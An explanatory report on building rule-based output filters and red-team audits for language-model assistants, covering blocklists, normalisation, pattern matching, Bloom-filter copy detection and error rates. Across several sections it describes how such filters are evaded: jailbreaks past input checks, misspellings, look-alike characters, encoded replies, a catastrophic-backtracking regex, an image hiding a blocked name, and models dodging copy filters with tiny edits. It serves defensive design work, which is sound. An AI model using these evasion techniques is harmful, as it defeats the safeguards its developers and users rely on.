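# Rule-based output filters and red-team audits as a first line of defence against harmful model outputs

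## What rule filters and red-team audits are

A rule-based output filter is a program that checks a language model's answer against fixed rules before the user receives it, and blocks, edits or flags the answer if a rule matches. People write the rules and can read them. A red-team audit is a planned attempt to make the same system produce harmful answers, in which testers record each attempt and grade each result. Developers who offer an assistant to the public often begin with these two measures and add more elaborate ones later. Both depend on a harm policy, a written statement of which outputs the service must not produce. Without one, developers cannot decide which outputs the rules should catch, and testers cannot distinguish failures from answers they merely dislike.

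### The path of one answer

Safety training takes place before the user sends a prompt. It changes the model itself so that it produces fewer harmful answers, for instance by having it imitate examples of good refusals. An input filter may then check the user's prompt and block it. If the prompt gets through, the model writes a reply, which may itself be a refusal. An output filter checks the reply and determines whether the user receives it. After delivery, staff and programs monitor past conversations for misuse that shows up only across many answers or accounts.

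A layered pipeline uses several safeguards in sequence, each of which should catch some of what the others miss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update on a model with strong hacking abilities, lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar sequence, from writing policies to investigating suspicious accounts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy such combinations, but attackers still succeed against safeguards at a high rate.

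*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a guard model, a trained classifier with no hand-written rules. The guard checked every prompt, and also checked the answer if the prompt's score fell in a middle range. The experiment counted four outcomes: the guard blocked the prompt, the model refused, the guard blocked the answer, or the user got an answer. Without the guard, the model answered 349 of 520 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and 178 of 200 unsafe prompts from a second set, XSTest. The model itself refused only about a third of the first set and a ninth of the second, leaving most of the unsafe prompts for other layers to stop.

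An output filter is useful even when another filter has already checked the prompt, because some harm first appears in the answer and can be caught only there. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) names two such cases: a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the safeguards) that gets past the input check, and a harmless request whose answer drifts into operational detail.

Filtering the response has its own drawbacks. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers placed on the prompt, on the response, or on both, using 1,250 conversations labelled by human annotators and, as a second test, 5,654 prompts from a public collection. Filtering only the response gave users the most useful answers, partly because the model safely handled many prompts that an input filter would have blocked, but filtering both sides let fewer harmful answers through. Checking the response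 also delays streaming, the word-by-word display of an answer. HaloGuard 2.0 reduces the delay by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, so that the service can stop an answer midway. This still can't undo an action the model has already taken through a tool, such as sending an email.

### What a filter decides

The simplest rule filter is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or names that trigger a rule when they appear. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the blocklist used with NVIDIA's video-generating models. The program reduces each word of the prompt to its root form, so that a plural or a past tense still matches, and looks it up in a fixed list. This blocklist is applied to prompts, while outputs go through a video classifier and a filter that blurs faces.

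Rules can also match patterns rather than single words. A regular expression, or regex, describes the shape of a string, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, so it can catch card numbers without listing them all. Other rules compare content with a store of known items. Anthropic, for example, compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of images that users upload with databases of known child sexual abuse material. A developer can also run this kind of comparison on a model's output.

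A classifier, by contrast, is a trained model that scores text for harmfulness, and the developer chooses the score at which the service blocks it. Hu and colleagues used Microsoft's commercial moderation service, which rates the severity of text in each category of harm, and blocked anything rated medium or higher. That cut-off is a fixed rule, but the score comes from millions of learned parameters, and nobody can point to the phrase that caused it. In the narrower sense, a rule filter contains only rules that a person can read, but Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, also count as "rule-based" a filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

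Every filter makes a decision about a single answer. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the service's options for an answer that breaks a rule by how much of the text is bad. If the problem is a phone number, the program can mask the number and deliver the rest. If the whole answer is harmful, the service can have the model write another or decline to answer. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a deployed output filter that combines dictionaries and classifiers and can block, correct or redirect the model's answers.

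### What an audit produces

A red-team audit produces a list of prompts that led to harmful answers, along with those answers and the test conditions. The practice comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. The same paper reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and repeats a concern that some red teaming is done more for show than to reduce risk. Unlike people testing a chatbot casually, auditors follow a plan and record and grade every attempt.

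The terminology is also unsettled. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, finds that the boundaries between red teaming and both algorithm auditing and content moderation have blurred. Wang and colleagues use "auditing" to mean automatically checking each output, which is what a filter does. Readers comparing surveys may need to check which activity "auditing" refers to.

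An audit's coverage is the share of a stated set of harms, languages and uses that the testers have tried. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) treats a view of a system's entire "harm surface" as the main aim of red teaming, though no audit tries everything. The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output was harmful. Dong and colleagues describe a common grader that is a keyword rule. It searches the answer for typical refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Such rules sometimes misclassify answers. In the Jev experiment, the refusal detector counted a harmless answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

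### First line and last line

The Cosmos paper calls its blocklist the "first line of defense". Kumar and Mishra's *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) calls checks on the finished output "the final line of defence". *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) says that safeguards applied to prompts and outputs while the model is in use are often "a last line of defense".

These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because they use "first line" in different senses. The Cosmos blocklist checks the prompt, so it acts first in time, and it is also the simplest check. A rule-based output filter is a first line in the sense that it is among the first measures a developer puts in place and among the cheapest to run. It acts late, after safety training and any input filter, and is the last check before the answer reaches the user. Both senses are legitimate, but confusing them leads to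 bad planning, because a team may assume that a stronger check after the filter will stop harmful answers from reaching the user. Monitoring is a stronger check, but it acts after the user has read the answer.

Most crude requests never produce a harmful answer, because the input filter stops them or the model refuses them. The output filter comes after both, so it also handles a higher proportion of unusual cases than the raw traffic contains, and word lists are weakest on those cases.

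### Why developers start here

Speed is the easiest advantage to measure. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a check that consists mostly of regex matching averaged about 0.24 milliseconds over 10,000 runs. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) also reports less than a millisecond for its regex layer. Both studies ran their patterns on prompts, but matching patterns against answers is the same operation, though answers are often longer.

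Classifiers take more time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per call for a model tuned for speed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guard models that judge responses. The one that returns only a label needed 68 milliseconds, and the one that writes out its reasoning first needed about 10 seconds. The studies used different hardware, so the ratios are rough. Still, at a million answers a day, 0.24 milliseconds each adds up to four minutes of computing, while 10 seconds each adds up to 116 days, enough to keep 116 graphics processors running around the clock if each handles one answer at a time.

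When a user complains about a blocked answer, the developer can also look up the rule and the words that triggered it, and fix the rule the same day. Wang and colleagues write that the errors of rule-based methods are easier to explain. Pattern-matching tools also give the same result every time on the same text, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

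A rule filter does not require retraining the model. *FLAME* (2025) argues for rule-based moderation partly for this reason, since an organisation can change its criteria as new kinds of harmful content appear. An output filter needs only the text the model produces, so a company can use one even if it rents its model and cannot alter it. The filter can also keep working after the model changes. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that fine-tuning (further training on new data) removes safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it can persist.

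A serious weakness of rule filters is that they match strings, while harm depends on meaning. *Aetheria* (2025) gives the example of words that are ordinary in a video game but alarming in a threat, and notes that deliberate misspellings defeat simple word lists. Wang and colleagues find early rule-based methods inflexible and less accurate than trained methods, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining static tools with other detection methods.

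This weakness is the main reason to run an audit beside the filter. A filter's log records only the answers it flagged, so a log with few entries may mean that the service is safe or that the rules cover the wrong words. Auditors look for the harmful answers that the filter missed. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing safeguards one at a time, to find the weak component, and also together, because parts that work alone can fail in combination.

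Developers already red-team more expensive filters, such as trained classifiers. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a system of classifiers, and none found a single technique that reliably extracted detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That result does not apply to word lists, but developers can red-team those too. They can also reuse old findings as OpenAI does, by keeping jailbreaks from earlier rounds and testing them again. This amounts to a regression set, a store of past failures that testers rerun after every change.

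### An assistant with a million answers a day

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000,000 answers a day, of which 100, or one in 10,000, are harmful under its harm policy. The model writes these 100 despite its safety training and any input filter, and they are counted before the output filter is applied.

Suppose a service produces 100 harmful answers in a day, and its output filter flags 60 of them along with 1,000 harmless answers. The 1,000 harmless answers it flags are false positives, and the 40 harmful answers it misses are false negatives. If the service blocks everything the filter flags, 1,000 users with legitimate questions get no answer, a harm called over-blocking. Turning these counts into error rates, and estimating them when nobody knows the true number of harmful answers, are measurement problems.

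Published false-positive figures need careful reading because studies define false positives differently. Hu and colleagues count every harmless prompt that ends in a block, whatever the model wrote or would have written in reply. They would therefore count a blocked harmful answer to an innocent question as a false positive, although the block is correct under the definition above.

The attack success rate is the share of audit attempts that produce a harmful output. Suppose testers make 200 attempts on the assistant, the model writes a harmful answer in 50 of them, and the filter stops 20 of those answers. The attack success rate is 25 per cent for the model alone and 15 per cent for the model with its filter, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the testers state whether they counted before or after filtering. Neither rate measures how often everyday answers are harmful, because the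 testers were trying to cause failures and most users are not. A service can have an attack success rate of 15 per cent while only one in 10,000 of its everyday answers is harmful.

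## Choosing which harms to check by rule, and writing the rules

A sentence in a harm policy, such as "the assistant must not reveal login credentials", doesn't specify what text a program should look for. To write the rules, a developer can take one policy sentence at a time, collect answers that violate it and similar answers that don't, and look for text that appears only in the violations. Often this is a particular word or a recognisable format. Sometimes nothing in the wording separates violations from harmless answers, and then a longer word list won't help.

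The topic of a harm is a poor guide to the kind of rule it needs. For example, "Do not reveal personal data" covers phone numbers, which a filter can match by format, and a particular person's home address, which it can match as a fixed string. It also covers descriptions that would let neighbours recognise someone, which no pattern can reliably match.

Commercial services divide harms in much the same way. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a developer reference page, lists the codes for why a model stopped writing an answer. There are separate codes for forbidden terms, sensitive personal data, possible copyright violations and possible safety violations.

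| What identifies the harm | Example | Suitable check | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string | A person's name, a slur | Blocklist entry | Blocks namesakes, quotations and discussion of the word; misses misspellings and nicknames |
| A fixed format | A card number, a password key | Pattern, with exceptions for sample values | Flags placeholders and unrelated long numbers; misses formats nobody has listed |
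| A known item | A passage from a copyrighted book | Comparison with a store of known texts | Flags long names and stock phrases; misses paraphrases and texts outside the store |
| A meaning | Dangerous advice, manipulation | Classifier or person, perhaps with a word list to select answers for them | A word list used alone blocks harmless discussion of the topic and misses harm in ordinary words |

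### Strings, formats and known items

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five names that were still blocked. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed in 2023 to filter out the false statements. Whether a statement is false depends on its meaning, but the filter matched the name, so it also blocked true statements about the mayor and anything about other people called Brian Hood.

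Slurs cause a similar problem, because members of the targeted group may use the same word with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. About 59 per cent of the posts used the slur in this reclaimed sense. A blocklist with those three words would flag all 300 posts, so if the policy forbids only derogatory use, more than half of the flags would be false positives. The posts were not prompts to an assistant or its answers, and an assistant may have less reason than a person to write a slur. False positives of this kind are probably acceptable in a homework helper, but a translation service cannot accept them.

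Formats are easier to match, but many matches are harmless. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched programming conversations with ChatGPT for strings that looked like secret keys. The search flagged 1,380 conversations, many of them because the model had written a placeholder for the user to replace. A small classifier cut the number to 209, and manual inspection confirmed real secrets in 111, or 8 per cent of the original matches. The true share could be somewhat higher, since the classifier may have discarded real keys. For an output filter, the obvious fix is to exempt common placeholders.

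*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) also used a trained model to sort pattern matches, in this case from source code. It reports that the patterns alone had a precision (the share of flagged items that are real secrets) of 50 per cent. The researchers built the test set from 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 false alarms, so this figure doesn't show how often such patterns are wrong in practice.

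Comparing answers with known items can guarantee that at least exact copies are caught. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that checked answers against an index of copyrighted text. If an answer contained a quotation above a set length, a second model rewrote it, and if rewriting failed, the system could decline to answer. The index never misses an exact match of 25 characters or more, so with refusal switched on, no quotation over the limit reaches the user. In one test on news articles, the longest sequence of characters shared with the original fell from 542 to 54, with almost no loss of factual accuracy.

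The guarantee doesn't cover paraphrase. The developer also has to choose how long a match to allow. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of 50 and 100 characters, and cite a report that the coding assistant Copilot blocks matches longer than 150 characters. If the limit is low, the filter flags the full names of institutions and other phrases that nobody can reasonably reword.

### Harms that no string fixes

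A manipulative answer may contain only compliments and questions that also occur in many harmless answers. Dangerous medical advice may differ from good advice by one digit in the dose, or only in who receives it. The same harm can also be worded in endless ways, so a developer who adds each new phrase to a list will never finish.

A list of terms can still identify a topic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a blocklist for removing material related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The researchers drew terms from 15,231 scientific papers and kept the 6,178 that a language model confirmed were relevant. In two tests the list caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, but its precision was 58 per cent in one and 44 per cent in the other. The terms include "immune complexes" and "subclinical case", which a medical student might need routinely. Wrongly discarding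 a training document does little harm, but applying the same list to an assistant's answers would probably make the assistant useless for teaching biology.

A topic list is better used to select answers for closer review. If it flags 1 per cent of the million answers an assistant gives each day, that leaves 10,000 to review. At a minute each, reading them would occupy about 21 people for a full working day. A classifier therefore has to check the flagged answers first, so that people read only the uncertain cases and the complaints.

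However, classifiers don't always identify the meaning correctly. Chance and Chang compared the outputs of eight language models and moderation systems with the community's own labels. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a guard model designed for conversations with assistants, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The posts were outside its intended use, but the result is still a good reason to have people who know the community's language handle appeals.

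### Building a word list: the EGS study

Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe a safety system for language models that teach schoolchildren. They began with about 20,000 harmful keywords, some taken from public collections of harmful requests. A language model checked candidates in context for benign or figurative uses, and people then reviewed them. Matching all 20,000 would still have produced too many false positives, so the researchers ranked the words by how strongly each indicated an unsafe example.

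The ranking uses a smoothed odds ratio. Let U be the number of unsafe examples that contain the word and U′ the number that don't, and let V and V′ be the same counts for safe examples. The score is

S = [(U + α) / (U′ + α)] ÷ [(V + α) / (V′ + α)]

where α, usually 1, prevents division by zero and keeps rare words from getting extreme scores. Take an invented sample of 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe prompts. A word found in 50 unsafe prompts and no safe ones scores about 54. A word found in 200 unsafe prompts and 20 safe ones scores only about 12, although it catches four times as many unsafe prompts. A word found in 3 unsafe prompts and no safe ones scores about 4. Without α, it would tie for first place with the word found in 50.

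To choose the cut-off, Fei and colleagues tried the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the ranking. The top 5 per cent, about 1,000 of the 20,000 terms, gave the best F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of harmful items caught). Experts then removed noisy terms and added high-risk expressions that the ranking had missed, drawing on experience from real use. The final list has 350 terms, so the experts discarded roughly two thirds of the terms selected by the ranking.

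"Commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex" can all score high, yet pupils use them in legitimate questions about law, civics and health. One example in the study is a question about the difference between free speech and hate speech. The researchers removed or down-weighted such phrases after checking how people used them. A phrase's score depends heavily on the safe examples. If these include few lessons on law, "commit crimes" will look more dangerous than it is. A developer should take safe examples from the service's own traffic rather than a general collection.

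Single words are even riskier. *Lattice* (2026), a study of guardrails for conversational agents, used a keyword filter for comparison that included "kill". A filter like that could block one of the safe prompts printed in the EGS paper, which is about killer T cells.

The F1 score fixes how the two kinds of error are weighted, so a developer may prefer to set a target for each. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this for a list used to remove discussion of misbehaving AI from training data. The list had to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10 per cent of the data. A list that catches every example used to write it may still miss new ones. A 10 per cent limit is tolerable for training data, but it would let an output filter block up to 100,000 of the assistant's million daily answers.

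EGS checks the pupil's prompt against 350 terms and blocks it if any match. A classifier then checks the remaining prompts, and the lower-ranked keywords are used only after that. Another classifier checks the answers in pieces of 512 tokens and stops the model if it flags one. EGS therefore filters outputs, but not with the word list.

The complete system, EGS, reached an F1 score of 0.852 on the study's own held-out test set, against 0.736 for the better of two rival guard models. On XSTest, which also contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, EGS scored 0.904 and that rival 0.951. Fei and colleagues attribute the lower score to deliberately stricter standards for children. EGS cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 74 to 6 per cent. When only the prompt checks were switched on, they helped more with direct harmful requests than with jailbreak attacks. Those checks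 combine the list of 350 terms with a classifier, so the list's own contribution is unknown.

A developer who wants a similar list for answers should rank the words again using answers, with refusals and supportive messages among the safe examples. A good refusal often repeats the dangerous word from the request, and a message offering help to someone in crisis may need the word "suicide", so a list built from prompts would block both.

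Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025), in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, used a quicker method, also for prompts. They used statistics to pick 550 words in a single pass, including "revenge" and "suicide", and planned no later revision. Their complete framework detected 98.71 per cent of malicious prompts, but they didn't test it for false positives, and a filter that flagged every prompt would have detected 100 per cent. They accept some false alarms because a flagged prompt goes on to further analysis and the user may still get an answer, but flagged prompts took 115 seconds on average, compared with 7 for safe ones.

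### Keeping the rules in order

Every rule should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. For a blocked name, the record might list the legal team as owner, a complaint from a particular date as the reason, and a review after twelve months. One of the names ChatGPT's filter blocked was "David Mayer", which many people share, and users spent days guessing which of them had complained. OpenAI then said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. If the rule had needed a named owner and a reason, someone would have had a chance to catch the error before users did.

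Some entries go out of date quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, keeps a list of web addresses where its analysts have found such material. According to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, 260,699 addresses appeared on the list during 2025, but on an average day it held only 6,923. Staff check the list daily and remove dead addresses the same day. Words don't go offline as addresses do, and a rule against a serious harm shouldn't lapse because nobody reviewed it in time. For most word rules, the expiry date should prompt a review, and the rule should stay active until its owner decides.

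Exceptions need the same records as rules. In a rule filter, an exception for a placeholder key affects only text that contains the placeholder, but an exception written for a classifier can also change its scores for other text. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, stating that reclaimed slurs were allowed. The model's average score for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13, but its score for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06. Rules avoid this side effect only when a string marks the exception, and no string marks a reclaimed slur.

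Each change to the list should create a new version, and the filter's log should record which version blocked an answer. Staff can then undo a bad change and explain why an answer was blocked when they review an old complaint. The record should also show where each rule applies. For example, ChatGPT's blocked names had no effect on answers delivered through OpenAI's developer interface.

Each language needs its own list and a reviewer who speaks it. An English blocklist containing "die" would flag almost every German answer, because "die" is a German word for "the". IWF's analysts report that some terms for abuse in one language mean something entirely different when translated into English. Lists can also fill gaps left by classifiers. Microsoft trained and tested its main text classifiers in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, but its tools let customers add blocklist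 entries as exact matches or regular expressions. In a forum post titled *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, a user describes adding a one-entry blocklist because the service missed a Cantonese word for cutting one's wrists. The blocklist then blocked prompts containing the word.

Whether to publish the list depends on what is in it. Publishing it lets users challenge mistakes and outsiders look for bias, but it also tells people which words to avoid. For some harms, the list would help people find the material. IWF gives its keywords only to member organisations, after its analysts have checked every term. A list that many people can test is harder to keep secret, and users worked out ChatGPT's blocked names together on social media. People can also misuse a name once they know it is blocked. A prompt engineer hid one in an image in barely legible type, and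 ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture.

Developers can publish the categories and reasons, offer a way to appeal, and show the full list only to auditors. Google's stop codes show the category but not the term. In a forum post titled *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, a user reports getting the blocklist code when asking for a Filipino translation of a lesson plan, with every adjustable safety setting turned off. The user can't tell from the code alone which word to change, so an appeal route needs staff who can look up the rule.

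## How the filter processes an answer

A blocklist entry is a sequence of characters, and a model can write the same visible word as several different sequences. The filter therefore converts each answer to a standard form before it searches for listed terms, patterns and passages from known texts. If it finds a match, it has to act on the answer. When a service streams its answers, the filter has to do most of this while the model is still writing.

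### Putting the text in a standard form

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, has separate codes for the ordinary letter "a", the wide "a" of East Asian typesetting, and the Cyrillic "а", which looks the same as the ordinary one in most typefaces. An accented letter can be one code, or a plain letter followed by a code for the accent. Unicode defines standard conversions between such forms. One of them, NFKD, turns wide letters into ordinary ones and splits accented letters into a plain letter and an accent. It does not change the Cyrillic "а", because that is a different letter, so the filter needs its own table of look-alikes. The filter should also delete invisible characters and reduce tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces to a single space.

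*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) describes a rule engine that does much of this. The engine checks text going into a model rather than the model's answers, but the steps would be the same. It applies NFKD, converts look-alike characters, and replaces digits that stand in for letters. It decodes seven common encodings, including Base64, which writes any data in 64 plain characters, and ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places. It then tries each of its 93 patterns on four versions of the text: the original, the normalised text, one with repeated characters compressed, and one in lower case.

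The filter needs several versions of the answer because every conversion destroys something that another rule needs. Turning digits into letters makes a card number unrecognisable. Converting Cyrillic look-alikes turns "сор", the Russian for litter, into "cop". Deleting all spaces exposes a word that someone has spelled out with gaps, but it also makes "risk illness" contain "kill". A developer can limit the damage by converting look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets and closing gaps only between single letters.

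The filter should decode answers as well as prompts, because a user can ask the model to reply in an encoded form. Many ordinary words are also valid Base64, so the filter should decode only longer strings and keep the result only if it is readable. It also needs a limit on the number of rounds of decoding, since one encoded text can contain another. A homework helper rarely needs to write long encoded strings, so a rule that flags any such string may be simpler there.

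To mask part of an answer, the filter must also record where each normalised character came from. For example, some fonts and documents use a single character for "fi", which NFKD turns into two letters. Every later position in the normalised text is then one too high, so a mask applied at those positions in the original answer would leave the first digit of a phone number visible.

### Searching for terms and patterns

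The Aho-Corasick algorithm, which dates from 1975, finds every term on a list in a single pass through the answer. Searching for each term separately would take 20,000 passes for a list as long as the one the EGS researchers began with. The algorithm first merges the terms into a tree in which terms with the same beginning share a branch. It then adds links that show where to continue when a partial match fails.

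Suppose a list contains the invented names "Anna Marie Cole" and "Marie Curtis", and the answer mentions Anna Marie Curtis. The program follows the first name as far as "Anna Marie C", but the next letter, "u", doesn't fit. A link takes it to "Marie C" in the second name, and it continues from there without rereading anything. The running time is proportional to the length of the answer plus the number of matches, however long the list is. Building the tree takes time proportional to the total length of the terms, but the program does that only when the list changes.

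The algorithm matches strings even inside longer words, so an entry "die" would match "diet". For most entries, the program should check that no letter comes directly before or after the match. This check doesn't work in Chinese or Thai, which don't put spaces between words, so a filter for those languages needs a separate program to divide the text into words.

Regular expressions can be much slower. Many programming languages run them by backtracking, which means trying one way to match the text and, if that fails, going back to try another. The pattern `(a+)+b` describes one or more groups of the letter "a" followed by a "b". A string of 30 a's with no "b" can be divided into groups in 2²⁹ ways, about 537 million, and a simple engine may try them all before reporting no match. A carelessly written rule can therefore stall the filter, and a user who discovers the flaw can trigger it deliberately.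 Some engines, such as Google's RE2, follow all the possible matches at once, which keeps the time proportional to the length of the text. To do this, they omit a few features, including back-references, which require one part of a match to repeat an earlier part.

For some formats, arithmetic can remove false matches. Card numbers satisfy the Luhn check, which doubles every second digit counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111 it is 30, so the number passes. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the check would clear about 900 of 1,000 random order numbers that a card pattern had flagged. The check can't distinguish a customer's card from a sample, so the number above, which payment companies publish for testing, belongs on the rule's list of exceptions.

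### Looking up known texts

To find copied passages, the filter cuts the answer into overlapping ten-word sequences (words 1 to 10, words 2 to 11, and so on) and looks up each one in an index made from the protected texts. A 309-word answer contains 300 of these sequences. An exact index of a large library takes a lot of memory, so developers often use a Bloom filter, which stores only a row of bits instead of the text.

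All m bits start at 0. To add a sequence, the program applies k hash functions to it. Each function gives a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence later, it computes the same k positions. If any of those bits is 0, nobody ever added the sequence. If all are 1, the sequence is probably in the index, though other sequences may have set the same bits by chance. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence, but it sometimes gives a false hit. With n stored sequences, the chance of a false hit on one look-up is

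p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The term e^(−kn/m) is the share of bits that are 0. The expression in brackets is the share that are 1, and a false hit requires all k positions to hold a 1. With 10 bits per stored sequence and 7 hash functions, kn/m is 0.7, about half the bits are 1, and p is about 0.82 per cent.

Each look-up has a 0.82 per cent chance of a false hit, and one answer needs 300 look-ups. If the answer copies nothing, the chance that all 300 are correct is 0.9918 to the power of 300, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one false hit is about 92 per cent. An assistant that gives a million answers a day and blocks on any hit would wrongly block more than 900,000 of them. Using 30 bits per sequence and 21 hash functions takes three times the memory but reduces the chance per answer to below 0.02 per cent, or fewer than 200 wrongly blocked answers a day.

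Requiring three hits in a row gives the same error rate as the larger index, p³ if false hits are independent, without the extra memory. The only drawback is that the shortest copy the filter can catch grows from ten words to twelve. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in their copyright filter, which joins consecutive 25-character hits into one quotation, so a 50-character quotation requires 26 hits in a row. The filter could instead confirm each hit in an exact index on disk. At an error rate of 0.8 per cent, an answer would need between two and three confirmations on average.

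A plain Bloom filter also doesn't support deletion. If a publisher grants a licence, the developer has to rebuild the index without that publisher's texts, because clearing their bits would remove parts of other entries too. A hit doesn't identify which text matched, so staff who handle complaints need the exact index anyway.

### Why near-copies pass

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a Bloom filter to test how much a filter against exact copies can achieve. They indexed the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection used to train the GPT-Neo models. An index of only the ten-token sequences that recur in the collection took 1.6 gigabytes, while an index of every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. 10,000 look-ups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

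The MemFree filter checks each token before the model writes it, rather than checking the finished answer. If the token would complete a stored sequence, the filter blocks it and the model generates another. A false match therefore changes only one token, not the whole answer, so an error rate of 1 per cent was tolerable. When the researchers gave the largest model the openings of passages from its training data, it continued more than 12,000 of them word for word without the filter and 4 with it. Those 4 passages were too rare in the collection to be in the index.

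Many of the filtered continuations were still obvious copies. When the model couldn't write the memorised token, it often wrote "&" for "and", misspelled a word or changed the spacing, and then returned to the original. One such change in every ten tokens is enough to pass the filter. The filter in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, had the same problem. Copied code passed when the prompt used a different naming style, and sometimes with an ordinary prompt because the model had changed a few capitals or spaces. According to GitHub's documentation, the filter ignored spacing, but Ippolito and colleagues suspect it didn't treat tabs as spaces, which would make the problem partly a failure of normalisation.

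The length of the sequences and the unit used to measure it also matter. A word in Russian or Czech may take several of GPT-Neo's tokens, because the model's vocabulary comes from English, so ten tokens can cover fewer words than in English. In one Russian test set, 43 per cent of the ten-token sequences in the correct answers were in the index, against 1 to 5 per cent in most of the English sets of similar length. A multilingual service should therefore count in words or characters.

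*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) computes the probability that a model continues a passage from its training data exactly, and the probability that it continues it with a few tokens changed. For one open model, 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57 per cent when near-copies were included. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an older model wrote the exact continuation with probability 0.143, and either that or one of two near-copies with probability 0.358. If a filter removed only the exact version and the model tried again until an answer passed, at least a quarter of the answers that passed would be near-copies.

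This problem is legal as well as technical. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that near-verbatim copies can infringe copyright.

A developer can't just add the near-copies to the index, because by Cooper and colleagues' count, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Indexing shorter sequences helps somewhat. If five tokens in a 50-token passage are changed, at least one run of eight tokens stays intact wherever the changes fall, so an index of eight-token sequences would still give a hit. But it would also give more hits on stock phrases, and it wouldn't help a method like MemFree much, because the model would only have to change a token slightly more often.

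Rewriting an answer with a second model leaves shorter copied passages than MemFree does, at least on news articles. Zhang and colleagues compared MemFree with their own rewriting system on two collections of articles. The longest passages that answers shared with the original articles were 73 and 164 characters after MemFree, and 54 and 50 after rewriting. The researchers think this is because the second model rephrases the whole text, while MemFree changes single tokens and leaves the surrounding text unchanged. They had further trained the model that wrote the answers on the articles used in the test, so it copied far more than an ordinary assistant would. Without any filter, about a fifth of its answers contained a quotation of over 100 characters.

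He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, dispense with the index. They run the main model beside a small "safe" model whose training data contained only public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, they mix the two models' probabilities in proportion to

p_safe^w × p_main^(1−w)

where w lies between 0 and 1. The main model has a budget for how far it may pull the mixture away from the safe one, and w rises when the budget runs short. The budget carries over from easy tokens to hard ones, and a prompt that looks like the opening of a memorised book uses up part of it in advance. On passages from 16 novels still in copyright, the method removed up to 75 per cent of the difference in copying between the main and the safe model. With a main model of 70 billion parameters and a safe one of 1.8 billion, generation took about 1.1 times as long.

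The budget limits the whole distribution of possible texts, so it also makes near-copies less likely, though it doesn't rule them out. It requires access to the token probabilities of both models. A company that rents its model through an interface usually gets only the finished text, so an index with rewriting is more realistic for it.

### What to do with a match

The simplest action is to withhold the answer. If the user sees only an error message, they don't know why, as happened with ChatGPT's blocked names. A fixed reply is just as easy to send, and staff can write it in advance to name the category, explain how to appeal or, for an answer about self-harm, give a helpline number. Withholding suits serious harms and rules that rarely block harmless answers.

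Masking works well for content with a fixed format, such as a phone number. If the filter masks one listed word in a set of dangerous instructions, the rest of the instructions remain.

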